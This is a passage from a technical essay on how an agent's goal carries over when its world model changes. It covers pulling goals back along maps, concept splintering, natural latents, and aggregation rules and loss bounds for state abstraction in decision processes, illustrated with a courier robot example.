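sum over x of p(x)·[ sum over y of φ(y | x)·S(y) ] = sum over y of S(y)·[ sum over x of φ(y | x)·p(x) ]

because both sides add up the same terms in a different order. The last bracket is the pushforward of p along φ. As with an ordinary map, no other fine goal satisfies the identity for every p.

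If the map is stochastic, however, a ranking of the old states is no longer enough to rank the new ones. Suppose an agent prefers old state a to b and b to c, and a new state maps to a or c with probability one half each. Whether this new state is better than one that maps to b depends on how much better a is than b, compared with how much better b is than c. A ranking doesn't contain that information, so the goal must assign numerical values to the old states.

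The same construction works when situations have features of varying strength. In the framework of Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a person judges an AI system's trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, by the strengths of certain features in it. If λ(ξ) lists the feature strengths of trajectory ξ and R lists how much the person likes each feature, the return is the sum of strength times liking, written ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩. Suppose a second, richer model describes the same trajectory by a longer list λ̂(ξ), and a matrix Ψ translates the richer list into the person's, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ). Then

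⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨Ψλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨λ̂(ξ), ΨᵀR⟩

where Ψᵀ is the transpose of Ψ, with rows and columns exchanged. Feature strengths go from the richer model to the person's, and likings go back the other way. If the person's feature "effort" is twice the number of stairs plus the number of doors, and the person gives effort a liking of −3, then stairs get −6 and doors −3. De Blanc's map is the special case in which the features are states and each column of the matrix is a probability distribution.

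### The staircase

A 2013 reply to de Blanc objects that U(φ(x)) is well defined but probably isn't the goal the agent wants. For example, an agent that divides a line into positions 0 to 9 and has the goal U(y) = y wants to reach the far end. If it later distinguishes positions 0 to 99, and φ drops the last digit, the pulled-back goal is 0 for positions 0 to 9, 1 for 10 to 19, and so on up to 9 for 90 to 99, so the agent walks to position 90 and has no reason to go further.

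The reply proposes to smooth the staircase. The designer begins with a prior over fine goals, a probability distribution that favours some goals over others before the old goal is taken into account. The agent then picks the most probable fine goal whose average over each fibre equals the old score. For the line, the reply suggests x/10. That goal has the right slope, but its average over every fibre is 0.45 too high. Positions 30 to 39, for example, average 3.45 instead of 3. The goal (x − 4.5)/10 meets the condition exactly. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which plan is best, as long as all plans run for the same length of time.

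The averages don't determine the goal, since they place only 10 conditions on 100 scores. The staircase meets them all. So does a goal that falls by 0.1 with each step inside a fibre and jumps up at the start of the next fibre, and an agent with that goal would still stop at position 90. Only the prior can rule these goals out. One candidate in the reply is a prior that prefers smooth goals, in which states one action apart have similar scores. If roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring positions, the staircase has a roughness of 9 and (x − 4.5)/10 has 0.99. (The smoothest goal with these averages differs slightly from that line and flattens out near both ends.) Other candidates are symmetry and simplicity, where a simple goal is one that a short, fast program can compute.

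The reply calls such priors *meta-preferences*, and accepts that the designer has to supply them. Suppose a robot is risk-averse in using one resource and then discovers a second. Its old goal does not determine whether it should be equally cautious with the new one. The repair therefore relies on the designer for distinctions that the old goal and the map don't provide.

A defender of de Blanc can answer that stochastic maps need not produce jumps. A map could send position 37 to old position 3 with probability 0.75 and to old position 4 with probability 0.25, for a score of 3.25. Treating the other positions the same way gives position x a score of (x − 4.5)/10 along most of the line. This fails near the far end because an average of old scores can't exceed the highest old score, which is 9, and position 95 would need 9.05. If the last ten positions must average 9 and none may exceed 9,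 all ten must score exactly 9. So no stochastic pullback can both keep the fibre averages and give the agent a reason to move from 90 to 99.

Giving up the averages allows a goal that rises all the way to the end. De Blanc's sensors would push the fit toward such a goal. If the agent can see the end wall only from position 99, a map that sends 95 to the old end with certainty has an infinite penalty, so 95 must score less than 9. The agent's reason to keep walking then comes from what it can see, and the old goal supplies only the preference for being at the end.

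The 2013 reply also argues that the agent may not need to fit a map, because the evidence for a new model often includes such a map. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light, but it also gave rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities. A physicist who adopted it therefore knew how the old quantities corresponded to the new ones.

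### Maps that cover only part of the new setting

A new model can also contain situations that correspond to nothing in the old one. If f is defined only on a part X₀ of the fine setting, S(f(x)) has no value outside X₀.

Stuart Armstrong calls a fine goal R a *refactoring* of S if R(x) = S(f(x)) for every x in X₀. A refactoring therefore equals the pullback on X₀ but can take any value elsewhere. A change of model *splinters* the goal if there is no unique natural refactoring.

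Armstrong's standard illustration is a sorting task. Bleggs are blue, furred, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. The old model records only colour, and the goal is to count rubes, so a red object scores 1 and a blue one 0. The new model also records texture, shape and glow. If these features have always gone together, any weighted sum of "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" is a refactoring, as long as the weights add up to 1.

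Then an object arrives that mixes the two kinds. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, uses a red, dark, furred egg with vanadium inside.

| Weights on red, smooth, cube, dark | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Red, dark, furred egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1, ½, 1, ½ | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The goal in the last row counts ordinary rubes perfectly although it subtracts a point for being red.

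Without the word "natural", any new object would splinter any goal, because "count red objects" and "count red objects except this one" agree on every earlier object. Armstrong therefore looks for simple refactorings and ignores negligible differences between them, which makes splintering a matter of degree. Adding detail to a model does not always cause splintering. For example, if the new model divides red into red and reddish purple, and objects of both shades are always smooth, dark cubes, the agent can count both shades as red and the weightings still agree.

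Unlike ordinary pullbacks, natural refactorings can give a different result in one step than in several. Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, and the model records only colour. If the agent moves to a wider world with the same model, the natural goal is still to count red objects, and adding shape to the model afterwards does not change that. But if the agent goes from the training setting to the full model in one step, it has no single natural goal, because the training scores fit "red" and "cube" equally well. Going through the colour-only model first hides this ambiguity. Armstrong concludes that an agent should compare each new model with the original training setting, not with its own latest extension of the goal.

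The linear translations of Lang and Forré have the same gap. If every possible trajectory has the same strength for "red" as for "cube", many matrices Ψ translate the richer features correctly. These matrices all give the same return on those trajectories, but they can give different returns once the two strengths differ.

Lang and Forré also give a case in which the missing distinction is dangerous. A person rates four blocks of code based on vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it and believes that none of the blocks is vulnerable. The ratings would therefore be the same whatever weight the person gave to vulnerability, and a program that infers the person's goal from them could end up rewarding vulnerable code. If the person also rates a fifth block with a vulnerability they do notice, the program can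 infer the weight, provided it knows what the person believed about each block.

Concepts differ in how many good extensions they have. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong says energy has a definite continuity from Newtonian physics to relativity. "Temperature" has at least two descendants, the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and how hot or cold a day feels. Armstrong's group has published a benchmark with images of smiling people captioned "happy" and unsmiling people captioned "sad". When the expression and the caption stop matching, the AI system has to produce several candidate interpretations of its reward.

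The data influence which candidates are worth producing. In another test, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and in the labelled images both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also be used to classify the images. Unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1 show that the two digits can differ, but not which of them the label was about.

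### Relations between models

Armstrong has a more general framework, in which a *generalised model* consists of features, a set of environments (the combinations of feature values that the model allows) and a probability distribution over them. A relation links two models by pairing environments in one with environments in the other, and it can pair one environment with many in either direction. No set of environments in one model may be more probable than the set of all environments paired with its members in the other.

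When the relation is a map f from X onto Y, this condition reduces to the pushforward. A set B of coarse environments can't be more probable than its preimage f⁻¹(B), the set of fine environments that f sends into B. The preimage can't be more probable than B either, because f links each environment in the preimage to one in B. The two probabilities are therefore equal.

In general, a relation does not determine a pulled-back goal. Suppose old environments a and b each have probability ½ in the old model, new environments c and d each have probability ½ in the new model, and the relation links both old environments to both new ones. The probability condition holds. But c is linked to both a and b, so if a scores 1 and b scores 0, c could score 0, 1 or anything in between.

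A 2022 criticism of the framework is that a relation specifies only which pairs are compatible, and many joint distributions can fit the same pairs. In the example, let t be the probability that a and c occur together. The probabilities of a, b, c and d allow any t from 0 to ½. The probability of a given c is 2t, so the pulled-back score of c can be anything from 0 to 1. The critic suggests replacing the relation with a joint distribution over pairs, from which one can recover the distribution of each model. Its conditional probabilities form a stochastic map, so a goal can be pulled back again, but someone has to choose t.

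The critic also argues that none of the proposed conditions on relations captures the most important kinds of model change, and that mathematicians can prove little about the framework until it is clear which relations count. Armstrong accepts part of this, and acknowledges in slides that features do not fit well into the formalism and that the formalism leaves out improvements to a model's probabilities. In the Filan interview, Armstrong adds that the framework may be too general, because it is easy to construct toy examples in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails.

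### Concepts that are certain to carry over

Some recent work looks for conditions under which the map from a new model to an old one must exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a *latent*, a quantity that the agent does not observe directly. If Alice has the old model and Bob the new one, Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

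Both latents must satisfy *mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies *redundancy*: X₁ and X₂ each determine the latent on their own. They call a latent with both properties *natural*. Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent.

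The proof in the exact case starts by fixing a value of Bob's latent, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. What Alice computes from X₁ is then independent of what she computes from X₂, but redundancy makes the two results equal. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent corresponds to one value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since the two are independent once either is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and of X₂ separately, which makes it redundant.

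If Alice has defined a goal S on a natural latent, the theorem gives the map f, and S(f(·)) is a goal on Bob's latent. Unlike de Blanc's agent, she doesn't need to search for a fit. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* lists this kind of translatability as one reason an agent might prefer one ontology to another.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, however. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ share an exactly computable quantity and are independent given its value, so most interesting cases are approximate. The agents must also agree about the observations, and a new model often makes different predictions. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times will see the right end, but the new model does not. The theorem can apply only to observations on which the two models agree.

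According to *Elementary Condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of concepts has a similar result, in which agents that divide up the same data well enough arrive at the same concepts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on change, describing how concepts split, merge and get new names as explanations improve. It notes that the boundaries of even high-level scientific concepts have changed repeatedly.

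Even when a concept carries over cleanly, the new goal can fail to distinguish between outcomes that the new model tells apart. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The median of a batch is heads or tails, whichever came up more often, and the two batches nearly always have the same median. Their theorem shows that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. If Carol's old goal was to own a coin that usually lands heads, she can pull it back to a model that tracks the exact bias. The new goal then gives almost exactly the same score to coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time.

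## Pushing a goal forward: what the map leaves open

The courier firm's table has twelve values, but a goal on the three places has only three, so the firm needs an aggregation rule to push the table forward.

### When a fine goal has an exact coarse version

A coarse goal S is an exact version of R if S(f(x)) = R(x) for every fine situation x. An exact version exists if and only if R is constant on every fibre.

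To prove this, suppose first that S exists. If x and x′ lie in the same fibre, then f(x) = f(x′), so R(x) = S(f(x)) = S(f(x′)) = R(x′). Conversely, suppose that R is constant on every fibre, and let S(y) be the value R takes on y's fibre. Then S(f(x)) = R(x) for every x. If f reaches all of Y, no other S works.

An exact version is therefore impossible if even two situations in the same fibre have different values, as the dry door and the wet door do.

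The firm could change the map instead of choosing a rule. If the new map sends x to the pair (f(x), R(x)), the coarse setting has five situations: a door worth 10, a door worth −6, a neighbour worth 7, a neighbour worth −1, and the depot. R factors through this map, and five is the fewest situations that allow this while keeping the places apart. But a planner using these situations has to know about the weather and the neighbour, which the simpler setting was supposed to avoid.

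### Maximum and minimum

Suppose the firm keeps its three places and wants scores that never undervalue a parcel, so that S(f(x)) ≥ R(x) for every x. The smallest scores that work are the maxima of R on the three fibres, which are 10 for the door, 7 for the neighbour and 1 for the depot. If the firm wants scores that never overvalue a parcel, the largest that work are the minima, −6, −1 and 1.

The same is true of any map that reaches all of Y. Write R^max and R^min for the coarse goals that take the maximum and minimum of each fibre, and f\*T for the pullback of a coarse goal T. For every T,

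R^max ≤ T exactly when R ≤ f\*T

T ≤ R^min exactly when f\*T ≤ R

where ≤ means "at most, in every situation". The first line holds because a number is at least as large as the maximum of a fibre exactly when it is at least as large as every member. The second holds for the same reason with the order reversed. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structure through maps, calls such a pairing an *adjunction*. The maximum is the left adjoint of pulling back, and the minimum is the right adjoint.

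William Lawvere showed in the 1960s that the quantifiers of logic are adjoints of this kind. Suppose R is 1 for a parcel that stays dry and 0 for one that gets wet. The maximum then assigns 1 to a place if some parcel left there stays dry ("there exists", the left adjoint), and the minimum assigns 1 if every parcel does ("for all", the right adjoint).

So the map and the order of the numbers single out two rules, which agree on a fibre only if R is constant there. Any rule that always picks a number between the smallest and largest values of R on a fibre gives scores between R^min and R^max.

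Merging states in a sequential task also requires combining their transition probabilities. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, compare three ways to do this when the aim is to reach, or to avoid, a set of target states. The first averages the probabilities over the merged states with equal weights. The second keeps an interval from the lowest probability to the highest. The third is a game in which an opponent picks a member of the fibre every time the agent enters it. They prove that the worst and best cases of both the interval model and the game always bracket the true chance of reaching the target. The averaged model can overestimate or underestimate that chance.

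The hallway with the locked gate shows how averaging goes wrong. In the averaged model, the robot has a one-half chance of reaching the street at each step, so a robot that keeps trying eventually gets out with probability 1, even if it started behind the gate. The interval model gives only the true but uninformative bound that the chance is between 0 and 1.

The game can give a narrower bracket than the intervals. Suppose the map merges two rooms, one with its exit on the left and one with its exit on the right, and a wrong turn leaves the robot where it is. The interval model allows a room where both turns fail, so its worst case is 0. In the game, the opponent has to choose one of the real rooms, and the agent then makes the correct turn, so the worst case is 1.

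### Rules that minimise an error

Someone who wants one representative score instead of a bracket can choose the number with the smallest error. That number depends on how they measure error.

With squared error, the best number is the weighted average. Let the weights w(x) in a fibre add up to 1, and let m be the weighted average of R. For any candidate score c,

sum of w(x)·(R(x) − c)² = sum of w(x)·(R(x) − m)² + (c − m)²

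The first term on the right does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = m. For the door, with the probabilities of the four contexts as weights, m is 2.8. The squared error at that score is 63.36, and a score of 2 would add 0.64.

If the weights come from a probability distribution p on X, the weighted average is the *conditional expectation* of R given y. It preserves the expected score under p within each coarse situation, and therefore overall. If every coarse situation has positive probability, it is the only coarse goal that preserves the expected score within each one. Under a different distribution it can be wrong, as it is for the robot that uses the door only in dry weather.

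With absolute error, the best score c is the weighted median. Raising c a little moves it away from every value below it and toward every value above it, which helps as long as more weight lies above c than below. For the door, any c between −6 and 10 has weight 0.55 above it and 0.45 below, so the best score is 10. The neighbour's weights are equal, so any score from −1 to 7 is equally good.

If only the largest error counts, the best number is the *midrange*, halfway between the smallest and largest values. The largest error is then half the spread, which for the door is 8.

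| Rule | Door | Neighbour | Depot | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 7 | 1 | Door |
| Minimum | −6 | −1 | 1 | Depot |
| Weighted average | 2.8 | 3 | 1 | Neighbour |
| Weighted median | 10 | −1 to 7 | 1 | Door |
| Midrange | 2 | 3 | 1 | Neighbour |

Each of the three places ranks first under at least one rule. Which rule suits the firm depends on facts the table doesn't include, such as whether the robot can check the weather before it commits to a place.

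*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* gives a condition under which averaging the rewards also averages the long-run values. Drawing a fine state according to a coarse state's weights and then taking one step with the fine dynamics must give the same distribution as taking the coarse step first and then drawing a fine state. If this holds, the expected reward is the same in both models at every later step, and each coarse value is the weighted average of the fine values.

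The locked hallway fails this condition. A robot that starts in either half with equal probability and goes forward is then either in the street or behind the gate. The averaged model puts it back in either half with equal probability, which in effect gives it a new chance to be on the right side of the gate. That is why the averaged model gave the hallway a value of about 8.2, although the true values, 9 and 0, average 4.5.

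### Four tests

A pullback gives the same result whether the map is applied in stages or all at once. For pushing forward, this depends on the rule. Suppose the first stage has two fibres, one with values 0, 0, 0 and the other with value 8, and the second stage merges them. Averaging all four values at once gives 2, but averaging in stages gives 0 and 8, and then 4. The results differ because averaging at once treats the four situations as equally likely, while averaging in stages treats the two groups as equally likely. Taking the plain average therefore involves an unstated assumption about probabilities. If the designer carries the weights ¾ and ¼ over to the second stage, averaging in stages also gives 2.

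The maximum and minimum are always the same whether computed in one step or two, because the largest of the group maxima is the overall maximum, and likewise for minima. The median can differ even when the weights are carried over. For example, three groups of equal weight, {0, 8, 8}, {0, 8, 8} and {0, 0, 0}, have medians 8, 8 and 0. The median of those medians is 8, but the overall median is 0 because five of the nine values are 0. Electoral districts can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats in the same way. The midrange can also differ. For {0, 8} and {8}, it is 4 in one step and 6 in two.

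Duplicating a fine situation can change a plain average, but not a maximum, minimum or midrange. When recording wind splits each dry column of the firm's table in two, the plain average for the door rises from 2 to about 4.7, while the neighbour stays at 3, so the door now comes first. If the average is weighted by the forecast, the door stays at 2.8. Duplicates can also change the median. Similarly, adding near-identical answers to a poll can change the result of a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up positions in rankings.

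**Does rescaling the goal change the result?** If the firm multiplies all its values by a positive number or adds a constant, every rule in the table adjusts its scores in the same way, so the ranking of the places stays the same. Other rescalings keep the order of the fine values but stretch some gaps more than others, which can change the ranking of the places. For example, the fibres {0, 9} and {4} have plain averages of 4.5 and 4. Taking square roots gives {0, 3} and {2}, with averages of 1.5 and 2, so the ranking reverses under the average, and also under the midrange. The rankings given by the maximum and minimum don't change, because they depend only on the order of the values. The same is true of the median if the designer always takes the lower, or always the upper, of two middle values. An average is therefore arbitrary when only the ranking of fine situations is meaningful. Multiplying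 by −1, which turns rewards into costs, swaps the maximum and the minimum.

Some coarse situations have an empty fibre, meaning that no fine situation maps to them. The locker that the robot cannot open is an example. No fine situation puts a lower limit on the locker's score, so the smallest coarse goal that never undervalues a parcel gives it the lowest score on the scale, or −∞ if the scale has no lowest score. No fine situation puts an upper limit on the score either, so the minimum rule gives the locker the highest possible score, just as "every parcel in the locker stayed dry" is true of an empty locker. A cautious planner that uses the minimum would therefore send every parcel to the locker, unless someone first removes the places that the robot cannot reach. The error-minimising rules leave the locker's score undetermined because there is no error to minimise.

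Learning algorithms need a convention for this case, which arises whenever they have no data about a coarse situation. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026), agents estimate the coarse reward of an action from the average of the rewards seen so far. Until an agent has tried the action in that coarse state, the estimate is 1, the highest possible reward, which encourages the agent to try it.

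| Rule | Two steps equal one | Unaffected by duplicates | Rescalings it respects | Empty fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Yes | Yes | Any that keep the order | Lowest score |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | Any that keep the order | Highest score |
| Plain average | No | No | Linear only | Undetermined |
| Weighted average | If weights carry over | If duplicates share the weight | Linear only | Undetermined |
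| Weighted median | No | If duplicates share the weight | Any that keep the order | Undetermined |
| Midrange | No | Yes | Linear only | Undetermined |

### There and back

Pushing a goal forward and then pulling it back loses whatever varied within the fibres. With the weighted average, the door's values of 10, 10, −6 and −6 all become 2.8, which hides the fact that the weather mattered. With the maximum, the round trip gives a goal that is never below R, and with the minimum it gives one that is never above R. Under all these rules, the round trip returns the original goal only if that goal factors through the map. A second round trip changes nothing, because the goal is already constant on every fibre.

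Pulling a goal back and then pushing it forward loses nothing as long as every coarse situation has a fine counterpart. Pulling back the scores 3, 2 and 0 gives four 3s, four 2s and four 0s. The maximum, minimum, average, median and midrange of four 3s are all 3, and the same holds for the 2s and 0s, so each rule returns the original scores. Adding the values would return 12, 8 and 0 instead. A score for the locker, which has no fine counterpart, would disappear. Averaging also requires every fibre to have positive weight.

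### When the choice hardly matters

If the values within each fibre differ by at most ε, every rule in the table gives a score within ε of every member. Suppose an agent picks the coarse situation y with the highest score A(y), and chance then decides which member x of the fibre comes about. For any other fine situation x′, with coarse situation y′,

R(x) ≥ A(y) − ε ≥ A(y′) − ε ≥ R(x′) − 2ε

so the agent gets at most 2ε less than the best fine situation. A weighted average can come as close to 2ε as one likes, if almost all the weight in y's fibre is on a high value and almost all the weight in y′'s fibre is on a low one. With the maximum, the minimum or the midrange the loss is at most ε. For the courier, ε is 16, so neither bound is any use.

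Small errors can accumulate in a sequential task, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) bound the total in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. Their coarse model averages the rewards and transition probabilities in each fibre, using any weights that add up to 1. The agent finds the best policy for this model and follows it in the fine setting, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

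Their main condition concerns *optimal action values*. The optimal action value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward for taking that action and behaving optimally from then on. If these values differ by at most ε between merged states, for every action, then the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the argument runs as follows:

1. The coarse action values are within ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1 of the fine ones. Averaging numbers that differ by at most ε adds an error of at most ε per step, whatever the weights, and discounting limits the sum.
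2. An action that looks best in the coarse model can therefore be worse than the truly best one by up to 0.2, if the model overrates the former by 0.1 and underrates the latter by 0.1.
3. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so in total it loses up to 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2.

No policy can earn more than 10 with this discount factor, so the bound is loose but informative.

Checking this condition requires the optimal action values, which usually means that someone has already solved the task. Rewards and transition probabilities are easier to compare. Abel and colleagues also consider merging states whose rewards and probabilities of moving to each coarse state each differ by at most ε. Their bound on the loss is then (2ε + 2γε(n − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where n is the number of fine states. With n = 100 and the same ε and γ, the bound is 1,802, which is uninformative because the agent cannot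 lose more than 10.

Later work tightens this bound considerably. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a version that counts only the coarse states and has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. This bound is 18.2 with ten coarse states, which is still too large, and 9.2 with five. The number of states remains in the formula because the condition limits each transition probability separately, and many small differences can add up to a large one.

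The count disappears if the condition limits the whole distribution at once. Zhang measures the mismatch between the coarse transitions and the pushed-forward fine ones by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If this mismatch and the mismatch in rewards are both at most ε, the value of a policy changes by at most (ε + γε/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ), which is 1 in the running example. The same argument applies to the optimal values, so the agent loses at most twice that amount.

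| Largest difference within a fibre is ε = 0.01 in | Bound on the loss | Result for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 2 |
| Rewards and each transition probability, 100 fine states | 2ε(1 + 99γ)/(1 − γ)³ | 1,802 |
| Rewards and each transition probability, 10 coarse states | 2ε(1 + 9γ)/(1 − γ)² | 18.2 |
| Rewards and total variation of the next coarse state | 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 2 |

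Kandemir and Çelikok have a similar result for tasks that last a fixed number of steps H. If merged states differ by at most η_R in reward, and the absolute differences in their pushed-forward transition probabilities add up to at most η_P, the loss per episode is at most H·η_R + ½H²·η_P. For ten steps and differences of 0.01, this is 0.6 out of a possible 10. The bound grows with the square of H because a transition error can occur at any step and affect the rewards of all remaining steps. They prove that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so the square can't be removed. They also point out that an agent that knows the fine reward exactly still doesn't know the coarse one, because it doesn't know how much weight each merged state should get. This makes bounds that hold for every choice of weights useful.

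All these bounds describe the worst case. Abel and colleagues tested the action-value condition on five small tasks with γ = 0.95, where the bound exceeds the highest possible value once ε passes 0.025. In a ten-state chain, increasing ε reduced the number of states without hurting performance. In a taxi task with 626 states, the agent's performance held steady until ε reached about 0.025, then collapsed. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing goal of delivering the passengers, which becomes unreachable once merging states hides a crucial fact. In a random task with 100 states, where many policies are nearly optimal, the loss grew gradually.

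Even when a bound holds for every set of weights, some weights can work much better than others. Approximate policy iteration repeatedly fits a coarse value function to the current policy by least squares, which amounts to taking weighted averages. According to *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020), approximate policy iteration can do worse than a method that adjusts the policy directly, by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. The paper also studies a variant that changes the weights as the policy changes. A bound in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights the errors by how often the optimal policy and the coarse one visit each state, so a bad merge of states that neither policy visits adds nothing to the bound.

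### Accurate values and good plans

A coarse model can have accurate values and still lead to a bad policy. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Li and Bertsekas, 2025) shows that if the optimal values of states, not those of actions, differ by at most ε within each fibre, the coarse values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. This was already known for ordinary maps, and the paper extends it to stochastic ones.

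The weights can be anything as long as a coarse state puts weight only on fine states that can map to it. Li and Bertsekas show why this condition matters with two states that the system never leaves, one with a cost of 0 per step and the other with a cost of 1. Each coarse state represents one of these states but puts all its weight on the other. Each fibre has one member, so ε is 0 and the bound implies exact values. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true total costs are 0 and 10, but the model gives about 5.3 for the zero-cost state and 4.7 for the other.

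When the weights are right, the coarse values are accurate partly because Li and Bertsekas let the agent choose its action after it learns which fine state it is in. An agent that sees only the coarse state can't do that. In the example of the two rooms with exits on opposite sides, suppose the robot earns 1 per step once it is outside. With γ = 0.9, both rooms have an optimal value of 9, so ε is 0 and the coarse value is exactly right. But a robot that always turns left never leaves the room with its exit on the right, so it earns 0 there instead of 9. The problem does show up in the optimal action values, because turning left is worth 9 in one room and 8.1 in the other. Abel and colleagues' condition therefore holds only with ε = 0.9, which makes their bound too loose to guarantee anything.

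Majeed looked for a bound of this kind on the loss in 1,000 random decision processes with 64 states each, merging states by their values alone, and found none, even when the merged states had exactly equal values. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) therefore splits the loss into two terms, one of which measures what the agent loses by having to act the same way in every state of a merged group.

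### Choosing what to merge

To use any of these results, a designer needs fibres whose members are close together. The *bisimulation metric* is a common measure of closeness. The distance between two states is the largest value, over all actions, of the difference in reward plus γ times the least average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. The metric itself measures how far probability moves, so the definition is recursive, but it has a unique solution. The optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them.

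*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the metric to bound the difference between a fine state's value and that of its merged group. The bound adds the state's average distance from the members of its group to γ/(1 − γ) times the largest such average for any state, so a single outlier can loosen the bound for every state. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to pairs of decision processes. This lets them compare a process directly with its merged version, and they obtain strictly tighter bounds than the standard metric gives.

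Merging every pair of states whose distance is at most ε can also group states that are farther apart than ε. If a is close to b and b is close to c, all three end up in the same group, however far a is from c. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) defines its groups by such chains. In its example with ε = 1.2, two states at a distance of 1.9 end up together because a third state is within 1.2 of both. The paper nevertheless states that a policy on the merged states loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), using an argument that treats any two states in a group as at most ε apart.

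That bound is false. A counterexample has 101 states, numbered 0 to 100, each with two actions that end the task. In state i, the first action gives a reward of i/100 and the second gives 1 − i/100. Neighbouring states are 0.01 apart, so with ε = 0.01 the chain merges all of them. With γ = 0.9, the bound would be 0.2. But a policy defined on the merged state takes the first action with the same probability q in every original state. It loses q in state 0 and 1 − q in state 100, so it loses at least 0.5 in one of them.

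Abel and colleagues require every pair in a group to be within ε, which avoids long chains but means the groups are no longer unique. If a and c are each within ε of b but not of each other, b can join either of them, depending on which pair the designer merges first. Abel and colleagues randomised this order from one trial to the next.

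## Best case, worst case or average

Each of the courier's three places comes first under at least one simple rule, so the firm needs a reason to choose one rule over another. That reason has to come from what happens after the robot commits to a place, since neither the map nor the table provides it. "Door" covers four situations, and its value depends on how one of them is eventually picked. If the robot picks, the door is worth as much as its best situation. If the pick is random with known odds, the door is worth the average. If an opponent picks, it is worth only as much as its worst situation.

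*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys ways to extend a ranking of objects to a ranking of sets, and shows that the result depends heavily on who picks an object from the set. In its smallest example, x is better than y, and the set {x, y} has to be ranked against {x} and {y}. If a lottery will pick the object, {x, y} is worse than {x} and better than {y}. If the owner of the set will pick, {x, y} is as good as {x}. Someone who expects the worst ranks {x, y} no higher than {y}.

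The answer can also differ from place to place. Suppose the robot can wait for a dry day without penalty but can't influence whether a known neighbour is at home. The door then gets its maximum, 10, and the neighbour gets an average, 3.

### When the robot settles the detail

If the robot can wait without penalty, both for dry weather and for a known neighbour, the places are worth 10, 7 and 1, and it should choose the door. Economists use the word *menu* for a set of options from which someone will choose later, and taking the maximum means valuing a menu by its best item.

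Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, treats valuing a menu by its best item as a special case. According to Barberà and colleagues, a complete and transitive ranking of menus values each menu this way if and only if adding menu B's items to menu A makes no difference whenever A is at least as good as B. The condition is sufficient for finite menus because they can be built one item at a time. By the condition, each new menu is as good as the better of the old menu and the new item, so the finished menu is as good as its best item.

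In practice, waiting usually costs something. Suppose each day is dry with probability 0.55, independently of the others, and each day of waiting costs c. A robot at the door in the rain can leave the parcel for −6, or wait an average of 1/0.55 = 1.82 days and get 10 − 1.82c. It should wait as long as c is below 8.8. The door is then worth

0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × (10 − 1.82c) = 10 − 0.82c

This value is at its maximum, 10, when c = 0. It has fallen to the average, 2.8, at c = 8.8, and it stays there for any higher c because the robot no longer waits. The maximum and the average are therefore the two ends of a scale that measures how easily the robot can control the detail.

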